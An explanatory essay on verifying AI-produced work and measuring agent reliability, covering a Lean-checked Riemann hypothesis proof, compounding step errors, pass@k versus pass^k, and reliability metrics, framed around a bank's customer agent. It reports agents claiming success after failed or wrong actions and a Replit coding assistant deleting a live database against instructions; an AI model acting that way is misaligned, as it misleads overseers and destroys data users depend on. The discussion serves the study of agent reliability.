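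Nobody could have predicted those lines, and even Alpöge did not foresee some of the central steps. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his announcement, in which he describes guiding the work to the right setting, after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". But a day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement.

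Lean splits the work between two programs. A large one, the elaborator, translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal formal language. A small one, the kernel, checks each step of the translation against fixed rules of logic. If $S$ is the statement to prove and $\pi$ is any text that someone submits as a proof, then

$$\text{the kernel accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } S \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ is true.}$$

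This holds for every $\pi$, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the text or how much chance was involved. Claude could have produced a different proof on every run, or failed a thousand times before producing one.

The guarantee holds only if the kernel is sound, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on this proof also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

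It matters just as much that $S$ is the right statement. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof verified in Lean, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* applies to this one:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

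For the first, Alpöge used a one-line definition already in Mathlib, which he had not written. For the second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine matched all 61.5 billion bytes. Identical output was useful for checking the proof but wasn't needed to find it. The same article quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that no human yet understood the argument.

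A checker certifies only the formal text. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The bank could make a similar mistake if it checked a field that lists the charge as 1% and then sent the customer a paragraph that lists it as 2%.

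### Tasks without a complete specification

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have already written down exactly what would count as success. A bank can likewise define exactly what makes a charge correct, but it can't do this for a reply to a widow who asks what to do about her husband's deposits. A good reply depends on what she already knows and what worries her, and the software may have no record of either. Staff may also discover some of their requirements only when they read a reply that breaks one.

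Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A program can check that a wedding plan stays within budget and that the hall has enough seats, but not whether the two families will enjoy sitting together. Many tasks similarly have some parts that can be specified and others that need human judgement. A plan that passes the checks is free of the faults they test for, but it could still be bad.

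### Errors over many steps

An agent that moves money, updates records and writes to customers can go wrong at every step. If a task needs all $n$ steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 50 steps, that is about 0.61.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
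| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Independence means that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Real failures often occur together. Suppose the agent picks the wrong deposit at the start of one run in 100, which makes every later step of that run wrong, and the other runs have no failures. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. If instead no run ever contains more than one failure, the 50 chances of 1% add up and the task fails half the time. A 99% success rate per step can therefore give a task success rate anywhere from 50% to 99%, and the 61% figure assumes that the steps are independent.

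The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. Suppose a check catches nine in ten faulty steps before they take effect, and the agent retries each of those steps once. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to about 95%.

Current agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Across 14 models, an average of 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as an error message or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not get past. Some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked.

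In another 10% of failures, the tool worked but left the records in the wrong state, for example because the agent had updated the wrong record. These calls are well-formed but have the wrong contents, and an agent may report success after making one. Li and colleagues could detect them because they had written checks for the correct final state of the database in each task. They also removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not verify. For live requests, the bank has no predefined correct state to check against, and it can't exclude customers whose goals are unclear.

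### Success once and success every time

An average success rate of 60% could belong to an agent that always completes the same 60% of its tasks, or to one that has a 60% chance on every task. Researchers tell them apart by running each task $k$ times. They call the share of tasks with at least one success pass@k, and the share with $k$ successes pass^k. If an agent completes task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and its attempts are independent, the expected values are

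$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. For the first agent, both figures are 60% whatever $k$ is. For the second, with five attempts, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a success and discard the failures. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one good attempt. Pass^k is the right measure for the bank, because each customer gets one attempt and acts on it.

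The second measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks almost every time.

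Newer models still show a large gap between average and consistent success. In tests by Li and colleagues, which ran each task 20 times, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 47.5% on all 20. Kimi-K3, an open model, completed 57.4% and 17.6%, so it trailed by about 9 points on the average attempt and 30 points on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

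*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar split on 87 tasks. A Claude Sonnet agent completed 24 of them at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents make the right decisions in analytical work. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% of its tasks labelled "go" at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three. It failed every attempt at the tasks labelled "divert", and repeating runs helps little when an agent never succeeds.

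### Measuring reliability

Repeated success is only one part of what people mean by a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times. |
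| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Divide by accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1. |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures), and the Brier score, which combines the two | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task. |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Have a language model review the record of the task. |

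The paper circulated in February 2026, and the published version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. They set the models' temperature to zero wherever possible.

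If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes task $t$, its outcome consistency is

$$1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric measures repeatability rather than success. With only five runs, an agent that randomly succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of zero, because some runs agree by luck.

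Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, while their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied a great deal. (The robustness metric compares average accuracy, so it misses changes that cancel out.)

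Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Part of the reason may also be that a small model that fails a hard task every time scores as perfectly consistent. The researchers give such repeated failure as the likely reason some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. The smaller models' consistency is therefore poor evidence that a smaller model would serve the bank's customers better.

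*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later applied the same framework to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and got a different result. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the average success rate was 93%, which left little room for inconsistency, because at that level the formula for outcome consistency can't give an average below 0.74. The agents' stated confidence was much less accurate, averaging 32%.

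If an agent's confidence reliably indicated when it was likely to fail, it could hand those cases to a person. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was almost useless for telling which tasks they had got right, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. For now, the decision to stop an agent should rest mainly on checks outside it.

The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds, which a program like the bank's charge formula could largely prevent. Preventing other mistakes requires limiting what the agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite being instructed not to. Forbidding an action in a prompt makes it less likely, but a permission rule in the database software can make it impossible. Likewise, the bank's payment system can reject any transfer to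 an account the customer doesn't own, whatever the agent writes.

Engineers can verify the software that enforces such rules. According to the Lean website, AWS uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for permission rules, and then tests the production code against the verified Lean model. The agent can still choose the wrong permitted action, such as closing the wrong one of a customer's two deposits. Before an action the bank can't reverse, the software can show the customer which deposit it is about to close and wait for her to confirm.
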